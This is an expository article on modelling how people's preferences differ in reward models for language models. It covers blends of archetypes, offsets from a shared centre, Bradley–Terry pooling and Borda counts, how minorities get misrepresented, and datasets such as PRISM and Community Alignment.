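# Representing human preferences as blends of extreme types or as deviations from a typical person

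## Three ways to describe how people's preferences differ

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the choices they make. Political scientists apply it to ballots, streaming services to films, and developers of language models to judgements about which of two answers is better. People disagree in all of these settings, so a model that learns from many people needs a way to describe how they differ. It can treat each person as a blend of a few extreme types, describe how far each person deviates from a typical one, or place people along continuous hidden traits, much as psychologists place them on a scale of extraversion. The choice is partly statistical, but it also affects how much a single policy, chatbot or film chosen for everybody reflects a small group's wishes.

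### From choices to scores

Most work on language models starts from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that suits the ranking of sports teams. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a score r. The chance that someone picks option A over option B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose one response to a question scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so people should choose the first response about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of 0 gives an even chance. Scores of 12 and 11 would also predict 73 per cent, so we can learn only the differences between scores from people's choices.

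To fit the model, the developer starts with the choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable. In practice, the developer minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the favourite and 1.31 if the person chooses the rival.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast a public chatbot leaderboard, which has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with the usual training data, in which each response is compared with one other response, once. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, and the new responses that language models can endlessly produce would have no score until someone compared them. Developers therefore compute the score from features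 of the text, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from the prompt and the response. A reward model is a function that computes such a score, which is meant to track how much people prefer the response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) divide it into two phases. Developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons. They then train the language model, by trial and error, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The people who made the comparisons take no part in the second phase, so any disagreement among them that the reward model did not capture cannot influence the language model.

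Standard practice loses much of the variation in people's preferences. Sun and colleagues interpret it as assuming that each response has one true value, that every annotator perceives that value with some bias, and that the differences in bias vary at random from one comparison to the next. These assumptions exclude an annotator who leans the same way every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, liken the result to a single imaginary user with the population's average preferences. In their example, 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 per cent prefer the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49 per cent always unhappy, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

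### A person as a list of weights

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more data than any one person supplies. Barreto and colleagues and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, independently arrived at the same economy. They split the reward into K features φ that everybody shares and K user weights w that belong to one person u:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

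Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and K is the rank of the model. The probability that person u picks y over y′ is σ(w_u · Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two responses' features. Training learns both the features and the weights from people's choices, so nobody has to name the features. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and estimates only the K weights. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well.

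The descriptions are easier to compare with an invented population of 100 people whose preferences concern two features of a response, such as how detailed it is and how warm its tone is.

| People | Weights (detail, warmth) | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | (1, 0) | want more detail, indifferent to warmth |
| 20 | (0, 1) | want more warmth, indifferent to detail |
| 10 | (−1, 0) | want less detail, indifferent to warmth |

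The mean is (0.6, 0.2), a position that nobody holds. If two responses differ only by one unit of detail, a person at the mean would choose the more detailed one with probability σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, while each of the last ten people would choose it with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The mean has the wrong sign on the first feature for these ten people, so it predicts the wrong favourite for them whenever two responses differ only in detail.

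**A blend of types.** Suppose there are K types, each with its own weights t_1, …, t_K. Every person's weights are an average of these:

w_u = a_u1 t_1 + … + a_uK t_K, with every a_uk ≥ 0 and a_u1 + … + a_uK = 1

This kind of weighted average is called a convex combination. The set of all permitted lists (a_u1, …, a_uK) is the simplex, a line segment for two types and a triangle for three. Averaging the types' weights is equivalent to averaging their reward functions, so Bose and colleagues treat each shared function as a type and put the user weights directly on the simplex. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), the shared functions score styles such as conciseness or formality. Statisticians use the same simplex for survey answers. For example, *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate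 Categorical Data* (2021) gives each person a list of proportions over K "extreme latent profiles". The types can also be prototypes, which are any learned reference points, rather than archetypes, the extreme points that archetypal analysis looks for.

Blends can represent only preferences within the convex hull of the types, which is the region they enclose. With (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) as types, all 100 people sit exactly at a corner. Without the third type, the hull shrinks to the segment between the other two. The point on that segment closest to (−1, 0) is (0, 1), so the model would represent ten people who dislike detail as people who love warmth. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that non-negative weights on a single shared function cannot represent two people with opposite tastes,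 so the model needs a second function that points the other way.

**A shared centre plus a personal offset.** Eldagla and colleagues themselves write each person's weights as a sum:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Everybody shares the centre w̄, and the personal offset δ_u can have either sign on any feature. Setting every offset to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, so it is easy to measure how much the offsets contribute. If the centre in the example is the mean, the three groups have offsets of (0.4, −0.2), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.2). The smallest group has the longest offset, more than three times as long as the majority's, and models of this kind usually penalise long offsets. The penalty pulls people toward the shared centre, an effect called shrinkage, which is strongest for those who have supplied little data.

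**A draw from a continuous distribution.** The remaining description starts from the population and treats each person as a random draw:

w_u ~ H

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this form, with an unknown distribution H that may be continuous. Poddar and colleagues drop the weighted sum. They give each person a hidden vector z, let the reward depend on z in any way a neural network can express, and infer a range of plausible values of z from a few of that person's choices.

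How well this approach represents a minority depends on the shape of H. A bell-shaped (normal) distribution with the example's mean and spread peaks at (0.6, 0.2), where nobody is, and puts about 18 per cent of people below zero on detail, when the true figure is 10. A more flexible H could do better, and *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) argues for leaving the shape open. It criticises the opposite simplification, in which the analyst fixes a small number of discrete groups in advance while knowing little about how the population varies.

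### Two meanings of "mixture"

Statisticians use the word "mixture" both for a population of distinct groups and for a single person who is a blend. In a group mixture, which psychometricians call a latent class model, each person belongs wholly to one hidden group. The 100 people above fit this model exactly. In an individual-level mixture, each person can belong partly to several profiles. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard, 2007) applies this kind of model to profiles of disability among elderly Americans. Gormley and Murphy applied it to the rankings that voters gave candidates in Ireland's 2002 general election.

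Suppose half of a population has weights (1, 0) and the other half has weights (−1, 0), so the two halves have opposite preferences about detail. In a second population, every person is an even blend of those two types, with weights (0, 0), and is indifferent to detail. In both populations, pooled choices split evenly on any pair that differs only in detail. An analyst can tell the two populations apart only by observing repeated choices by the same person.

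Group mixtures are a special case of blends. *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (2026) calls an individual "pure" if all of that person's weight is on one component and "mixed" otherwise. If everyone is pure, the model reduces to an ordinary group mixture.

A model that describes people as blends of profiles can also be rewritten as one that puts each person in a single group, since Erosheva and colleagues proved the two kinds of mixture formally equivalent. The rewritten model needs many more groups, as *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* (2016) explains. In these survey models, each answer comes from one profile, so every possible pattern of profiles across the answers becomes its own group. Three profiles and ten questions allow 3^10, or 59,049, patterns. The claim that people "fall into groups" therefore means little unless we know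 how many groups are allowed.

### What to ask of a description

Predictive accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a description, since a model could mispredict the ten dissenters in the example and still predict most choices correctly. Three further questions help determine whether a description is fit for use.

A fitted model should keep minority values, so the −1 of the last ten people should still be recoverable from it. That value can't be recovered from the mean or from a blend without the right third type.

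A summary of people's preferences can hide disagreement, because it can look the same for a united population and a divided one. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found that even the most popular language model in their American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's top choice among the handful shown. They also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. Panels of white participants appeared to produce higher average satisfaction across the population than representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off.

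*Does it support honest aggregation?* Honest aggregation combines preferences by a stated rule that shows who disagrees and gives people little reason to misreport. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to many people combines their preferences, whether or not the developer intends it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a social-choice assumption and notes that it can reward strategic answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the training loss as an unstated voting rule, often the Borda count, which awards points by rank. A stated rule can also be open to manipulation. Suppose a developer announces that the chatbot will follow the mean of everyone's reported weights. If the ten people who dislike detail, a tenth of the population, report (−8, 0) instead of (−1, 0), the mean on detail falls from 0.6 to −0.1 and the decision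 is reversed.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Much of the evidence on how well these descriptions fit real people comes from two public datasets that record who made each choice.

PRISM dates from late 2023. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The British and American samples roughly match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but participants overall were disproportionately white, Western and educated. After a survey about their background and values, 1,396 of them talked with language models from a set of 21. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected the person's values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider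 from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time. The study collected 8,011 conversations, and the median participant judged 19 sets of answers.

Community Alignment is a larger dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 judgements from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. For each judgement, an annotator picked the best of four responses. The median annotator gave 67 judgements over 26 conversations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people react to the same responses. PRISM participants wrote their own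 prompts, so differences in taste are harder to separate from differences in subject. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries.

The datasets also differ in the responses they show people. If two responses contain equal detail, the first entry of Δ is zero, and someone who loves detail and someone who hates it both choose either response with probability σ(0) = 0.5. No method can recover their taste for detail from such pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four responses sampled from a language model in the usual way included none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. For Community Alignment, they instead told a model to write several responses together that represented diverse values. They tested this technique on PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge to pick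 the response closest to a given value. Models fine-tuned on the original PRISM responses barely moved toward that value, while models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied ones beat their unmodified versions in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A method may therefore find no personal differences in PRISM because the responses were too similar, even if people's preferences differ.

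## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Most developers who train a language model on human feedback fit one reward model to everyone's choices. The training loss uses the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not who made it. Barreto and colleagues object that the resulting model fits an imaginary average person. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for differences in how people use rating scales, makes the same objection. Blends, offsets and continuous traits are all attempts to improve on this baseline.

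### Pooled choices and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a single reward model learns from pooled choices when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Their main result is that, if every pair of responses comes up equally often and the data are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is its average share of wins against the other responses.

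Take the population of 100 from the previous section and three responses: A = (1, 0) has more detail, B = (0, 1) has more warmth, and C = (−1, 0) has less detail. Suppose people always choose the response they score higher and split evenly when indifferent. The 70 who want detail rank them A, B, C. The 20 who want warmth put B first and are indifferent between A and C. The 10 dissenters rank them C, B, A.

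| Pair | Actual share choosing the first | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A over C | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A's Borda count is the average of 0.70 and 0.80, or 0.75. B's is 0.60 and C's is 0.15. The fitted scores have the same order, with A about 0.49 above B and B about 1.51 above C.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference. For a response a, this condition is

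Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every other response c

where p(a, c) is the actual share of people who choose a over c. The left side is the total of a's predicted win rates and the right side is the total of its actual ones. The model therefore gets each response's total right, even though all three individual predictions in the table are wrong. Now suppose that a has a larger actual total than b but no higher a score. Its predicted chance against any third response would be no better than b's, and its chance against b itself would be at most even. Its predicted total could not then exceed b's, which contradicts the assumption, because predicted and actual totals are equal.

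The fit gets individual pairs wrong because a single list of scores can't match all three shares. Matching 0.70 and 0.90 would take score gaps of 0.85 and 2.20, which would put A over C at 0.95 when the true share is 0.80. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit is the closest match score differences allow in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

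A Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. If the ten dissenters cared ten times as much, their weights would become (−10, 0). They would still cast the same votes, so the Borda counts would stay at 0.75, 0.60 and 0.15, but the average rewards would change from 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6 to −0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which reverses the order. With logistic noise in people's choices, the Borda counts would reflect a little of this intensity, because people with stronger feelings choose more consistently. Even then, A's Borda count would fall only from 0.66 to 0.64.

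Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the pooled reward model gives that information a lower score, although it matters a great deal to the few who need it. A Borda count in effect converts each person's score for a response into its rank among all the responses before averaging, which compresses strong likes and dislikes. The researchers don't consider this purely a defect, because a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

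The pooled order can be wrong even when the majority favours the response with the higher average in every pair. In one of their examples, 60 per cent of people score response a at 10 and the rest score it at 0. Response b gets 3 from 90 per cent and 1 from the rest, and everybody gives c a 2. Majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, in line with the averages of 6, 2.8 and 2. Yet the pooled model puts b first, because b beats c by a much larger majority than a does. They also find that, under mild conditions, the pooled order matches the order of average rewards if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each.

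The ranking also depends on which responses the developer puts into the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to unevenly sampled responses and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose people's preferences stay the same, but 80 per cent of the sampled responses are like C, and A and B make up 10 per cent each. If a contest between identical responses counts as even, A now wins 76 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 80 per cent, so B overtakes A.

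Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, after estimating how much different political groups valued each answer. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

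### Why a smaller group fares worse

The Bradley–Terry model can match a pair's vote share exactly when that is the only pair to fit. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states this as a lemma in which the fitted probability for a pair in the training data equals the fraction of annotators who chose that response. Pukdee and colleagues' result limits the lemma, because when comparisons among three or more responses overlap, there may be no set of scores that matches all the vote shares, as in the table.

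Li and colleagues call this majority voting, although the fitted probability still reflects the size of the minority. The minority's preference is lost when the developer trains the language model to maximise the score, because the model then gives the majority's answer every time, even with the 51-to-49 split in the earlier example.

Their second lemma concerns two groups that disagree. Let m be the larger group's share of the population, and let p_maj and p_min be the probabilities that members of the larger and smaller groups choose a given response. The pooled probability is m·p_maj + (1 − m)·p_min, so the errors are

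smaller group: m · |p_maj − p_min|
larger group: (1 − m) · |p_maj − p_min|

Excluding the 20 people who want warmth, the 70 in the majority always choose A over C and the ten dissenters never do, so the pooled prediction for A is 0.875. It is off by 0.125 for the majority and by 0.875 for the dissenters. With a majority of 190, the error for the dissenters would rise to 0.95. Li and colleagues accept that a single shared preference may be a reasonable assumption for factual accuracy or safety, but reject it for matters such as style, where they give each user a personal component.

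### Predicting a spread of scores

A Bradley–Terry model can express a divided vote only by moving two scores closer together, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The same small gap could mean that everybody finds the responses nearly equal or that people hold strong and opposite views. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a beats b is

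Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores, so the spread can have more than one peak. Both versions learn from the same data as before, namely which response won each comparison.

To test the method, the researchers used a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The standard could be inferred from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured r², the proportion of variation in scores explained by the response, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined.

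The spread also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25 per cent of a set of jailbreaks. Ranking responses by the lowest 1 per cent of the ten-score spread instead reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. These results concern a conflict between two sets of instructions, and a language model supplied many of the labels, so they are only indirect evidence about disagreement between people.

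Fang and colleagues prove that the scale is arbitrary in the mean-and-variance version. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the size of the true spread. This doesn't affect r², which is a ratio. To fix the scale, they add two yes-or-no labels to a sample of responses, recording whether each response clears a lower and a higher quality threshold. If about 84 per cent of judgements clear the lower threshold and 16 per cent clear the higher one, the mean lies midway between the two and the standard deviation is half the distance between them. In their experiments on real preference datasets, they derived these labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the recovered scale depends on those models' standards, which may differ from the annotators'.

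Both versions also draw the two responses' scores independently, as if a different person judged each one. In the example, A's true score is 1 for 70 people, 0 for 20 and −1 for 10, and each person's score for C is the negative of their score for A. If ties are split evenly, independent draws put A ahead of C 86 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 80 per cent. The difference arises because independent draws leave out who holds which scores, including that the 10 people who dislike A are the same 10 who like C. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the true spread. Even a correct spread for each response would not identify the dissenters or predict what else they like.

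### Reward models on divisive pairs

The lemma on vote shares suggests that an ordinary reward model should at least give similar scores to two responses that divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* on data from real annotators. They released the individual judgements behind two datasets previously available only with combined labels: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of about 12,000. Annotators favoured opposite responses on 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

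The researchers read samples of these pairs and concluded that factors such as style, complexity or an ambiguous prompt had influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements. Length was the most common cause, at 38 per cent in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in 14 and 24 per cent, respectively.

They then trained reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One HelpSteer2 model, trained to predict combined ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a favourite. The gap was 1.22 points when they disagreed, but slightly larger, at 1.34, when annotators on both sides had a strong preference.

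A small gap was also useless as a warning of disagreement. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen divisive pair would look more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing would score 0.5, and the reward models with a single score per response scored between 0.40 and 0.49. This is consistent with the lemma, which covers pairs in the training data and assumes that the model can give each response any score. For new pairs, the network has to predict disagreement from the text. Developers often reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, which removes the evidence of a split, but models trained on every annotator's label did no better.

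Distributional models did somewhat better on the same test. The original mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but its held-out accuracy was 53 and 57 per cent, about ten points below the ordinary models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved it by training on ties and on the strength of each preference, and by allowing the two responses' scores to be correlated. This version matched the ordinary models' accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at detecting divisive pairs. A model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which means it would still rank roughly one in three such comparisons wrongly.

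A later study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), points in the same direction with far more annotators per item. It collected 25 judgements on each of 750 individual responses and 500 pairs of responses, all answering open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Scores from six leading reward models, and from language models acting as judges, correlated less strongly with the average human rating where annotators disagreed most. Part of the drop may be statistical, because average ratings tend to bunch together when opinions split, which lowers any predictor's correlation with them.

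More flexible models can represent how raters disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its score distributions more often have several peaks when human raters are more divided. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small ensemble of reward models that matches the observed vote shares better than any single deterministic model can.

Matching the vote shares does not establish which camps exist. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, half of a population ranks the options B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B. In a second population, the halves rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but everyone's second choice is A in the first and B in the second. An ensemble could therefore match every vote share and still pick the wrong compromise.

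### What anonymous choices leave open

Some disagreement in ratings doesn't reflect differences between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found identical items in PRISM with very different ratings, including an ordinary reply to "Hello", where it is hard to see what a rater could genuinely prefer. A reward model that treated all such variation as differences in values would be fitting noise.

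Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe three populations of annotators in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that would each split 50–50 if forced to choose between two responses. Everyone may be answering inconsistently, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may consider the responses tied and pick one arbitrarily. A developer would want to average out the inconsistency, personalise for the firm preferences and ask a further question about the ties. The researchers prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably distinguish these populations, however much data it uses.

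Asking the same person twice shows whether a disagreement lasts. If the two possible choices are coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between one person's two answers measures lasting disagreement. It equals twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. In the firmly divided population, these rates are 50 per cent and zero, so the covariance is 1, its maximum. In the other two populations, both rates are 50 per cent, so it is zero. Distinguishing ties from inconsistency requires a third option, "no preference". An and Du report a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparisons between two responses may not be enough to separate hidden groups with different preferences, so developers need richer feedback.

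Anonymous data are also not enough to find the response with the highest average reward. Suppose everybody scores response a at 0, while half the population scores b at 3 and the other half scores it at −1. The average for b is 1. If the two halves instead scored b at 1 and −3, its average would be −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both and be wrong for one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this example for people who always choose the response they score higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem is impossible to solve under any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry, even with only two responses and two types of user.

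Shirali and colleagues also considered the more modest goal of estimating only the variance in people's reward differences and using it to correct DPO. Anonymous data are inadequate for this too, at least for methods that minimise an average loss over data points, as nearly all practical training does. Two choices from each person are enough, and they can concern different questions. They train a second model to predict how often one person would make both of two given choices. Giving that model the same choice twice yields the average, across people, of the squared probability of making that choice. Subtracting the square of the average probability leaves the variance of the probabilities, and dividing by the squared slope of σ gives the approximate variance of the reward differences.

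For the choice between A and C, this calculation gives clearly different answers for the two populations in the previous section that split evenly on detail. Where half the people love detail and half hate it, the two groups choose A with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and the estimated variance is about 2.3. The true variance is 4, so the approximation is rough, but it does show the division. Where everybody is indifferent, both the estimate and the true variance are zero.

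With richer data, in which every type of user labels every comparison, a modified DPO loss will find the policy that is best for average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a reward model trained with the modified loss agreed with the true average reward on 93.9 per cent of test cases, against 89.6 per cent with ordinary training. To use the disagreements too, the researchers suggest learning a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabelling the data with the result. This needs less data, but the developer must train and store a model for every type.

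Any method that describes how individuals differ therefore needs data that link each person's choices. An arbitrary identifier, like those in PRISM and Community Alignment, is enough. Even with identifiers, strength of feeling is hard to measure. A person who chooses C over A every time may care intensely about brevity or may simply be consistent, and a Bradley–Terry model gives large weights in both cases.

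## Describing people as blends of extremes

When choices are linked to individuals, an analyst can estimate each person's weights, but the resulting table of numbers is long and hard to interpret. Archetypal analysis summarises such a table with a few extreme types, called archetypes, and describes each person as a blend of them. Cutler and Breiman (1994) introduced the method in *Archetypal Analysis*. It grew out of work on air pollution models, where simulating a day of ozone chemistry took about a day of computing, so researchers could model only a few days and had to choose them well.

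Cutler and Breiman also analysed six head measurements that the Swiss army had taken from each of 200 soldiers to help design face masks. They first tried principal component analysis, a standard way to find a few patterns that reconstruct a dataset. Its patterns matched no possible head, and some contained negative distances between points on the face. Archetypal analysis adds constraints that rule out such results.

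### Two constraints and an objective

Suppose N people have positions w_1, …, w_N, which could be preference weights or scores on a questionnaire. Each of the K archetypes must be a convex combination of the people:

t_k = b_k1 w_1 + … + b_kN w_N, with every b_ku ≥ 0 and b_k1 + … + b_kN = 1

The method then approximates each person as a blend of the archetypes, with weights a_u1, …, a_uK that are also non-negative and sum to one.

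The analyst chooses K and looks for the a's and b's that minimise the total squared error, which is the squared distance between each person's true position and the approximation, summed over everybody:

Σ_u ‖w_u − (a_u1 t_1 + … + a_uK t_K)‖²

A single archetype fits best at the mean of the data. With more than one, Cutler and Breiman prove that some best solution has every archetype on the boundary of the data's convex hull. Moving an archetype that lies inside the hull directly away from another one enlarges the region that blends can reach, so the error can't rise.

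Finding all the numbers at once is hard, but finding the a's is easy if the archetypes are fixed, and vice versa. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Pick K people at random as the starting archetypes, preferably not too close together.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed. For each person, find the closest blend of archetypes and record its a's.
3. Hold the a's fixed and update one archetype at a time. For each person who has some weight on it, work out where it would have to be to make that person's approximation exact. Average these positions, weighting each by the square of the person's a, and move the archetype to the closest point in the data's convex hull.
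4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error barely falls.

The method requires everyone's position as input. A personality questionnaire gives these positions directly, but choices between chatbot responses don't, so reward models such as PAL and LoRe learn the shared functions and each person's blend at the same time.

### Three groups and two archetypes

In the earlier example of 100 people who differ over detail and warmth, 70 are at (1, 0), 20 at (0, 1) and 10 at (−1, 0). Three archetypes, one at each of these points, reproduce everyone's preferences exactly.

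If we allow only two archetypes, we can hold one at (1, 0), where the majority is, and start the other at (0, 1). The closest blend for the ten dissenters is then (0, 1) itself, at a squared distance of 2 per person, so the total error is 20. Step 3 moves the second archetype to the average of the 20 and the 10, (−0.33, 0.67). The next round moves it to (−0.38, 0.62), and it settles near (−0.40, 0.60) with an error of about 12.7. If the majority's archetype were also free to move, it would shift by less than 0.01.

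| Position of the second type | Total squared error | The 20 warmth-lovers appear at | The 10 dissenters appear at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 20 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 20 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (−0.40, 0.60), the best | 12.7 | (−0.21, 0.51) | (−0.40, 0.60) |

The best second archetype matches neither minority. It gives the dissenters a taste for warmth that they don't have, and the warmth-lovers a mild dislike of detail. The dissenters' favourite of the three responses in the previous section is C, the one with less detail. The model scores the warmer response B at 0.60 for them and C at 0.40, so it predicts the wrong favourite. Although there are only ten dissenters, they account for more than half of the remaining error.

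A smaller minority has even less influence. With one dissenter instead of ten, the second archetype is near (−0.05, 0.95), and the model describes the dissenter as someone who loves warmth. A third archetype would still represent that one person exactly.

A corner of the convex hull can't be a blend of other points in the hull, so anyone at a corner without an archetype will be misrepresented. *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (Bauckhage, 2014) shows that when the number of archetypes, K, equals the number of corners, placing one at each corner is the unique best solution, and that with fewer archetypes some error is unavoidable. Using extreme types therefore keeps a minority from being misrepresented, however small it is, but only if there are enough types.

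The number of extreme types needed depends on the number of features. The example has two features and three corners. Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* that the number of extreme points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With dozens of features, a large share of the population could be at corners, and a short list of types would not cover them all.

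### Extremes compared with averages

The usual alternative is k-means clustering, which divides people into K groups, each represented by its centroid, so as to minimise the squared distance from each person to the nearest centroid. With two groups, the best division of the example puts the 70 in one group and the two minorities in the other. The minorities' centroid is (−0.33, 0.67), the point the algorithm above reached after one round. The error is 13.3, slightly more than the 12.7 for archetypes. Archetypal analysis can never do worse on this measure, because it could place its archetypes at the centroids, and each person's closest blend would then be at least as close as the nearest centroid.

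Three centroids also reproduce the 100 people exactly, so archetypes have no advantage when each person belongs wholly to one group. They help when some people are in between. If we add ten people at (0.5, 0.5), who like detail and warmth equally, three archetypes still reproduce everyone exactly, because the new people are an even blend of two of them. The best three-group clustering puts the new people with the warmth-lovers, which moves that group's centroid to (0.17, 0.83), where there is nobody.

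A group's centroid also moves inwards when its members vary. Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2020) compare clustering with archetypal analysis on a classic dataset of iris flowers in *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis*. The centroid for one species has a sepal length of 6.8 centimetres, compared with 7.8 for the corresponding archetype. They consider clustering more natural when there is reason to expect separate groups.

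Fuzzy clustering allows partial membership in clusters but still uses centroids. *Biarchetype Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and Gual-Arnau, 2023) applied it to data on national happiness, including income and healthy life expectancy. Two countries with quite different values were equally far from the same centroid and belonged to its cluster to degrees of 79 and 94 per cent. Archetypal analysis produced an ideal happy country, called Utopia, and an ideal unhappy one, called Dystopia. It described the first country as 43 per cent Utopia and the second as 13 per cent. The blend shows where each country lies between the extremes, whereas distance from a centroid doesn't show the direction in which a country differs from it.

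### Survey answers and partial membership

Squared distance suits measurements better than yes-or-no answers. Seth and Eugster (2014), in *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis*, therefore blend probabilities instead. If θ_jk is the chance that a pure example of type k says yes to question j, then person u says yes with probability

a_u1 θ_j1 + … + a_uK θ_jK

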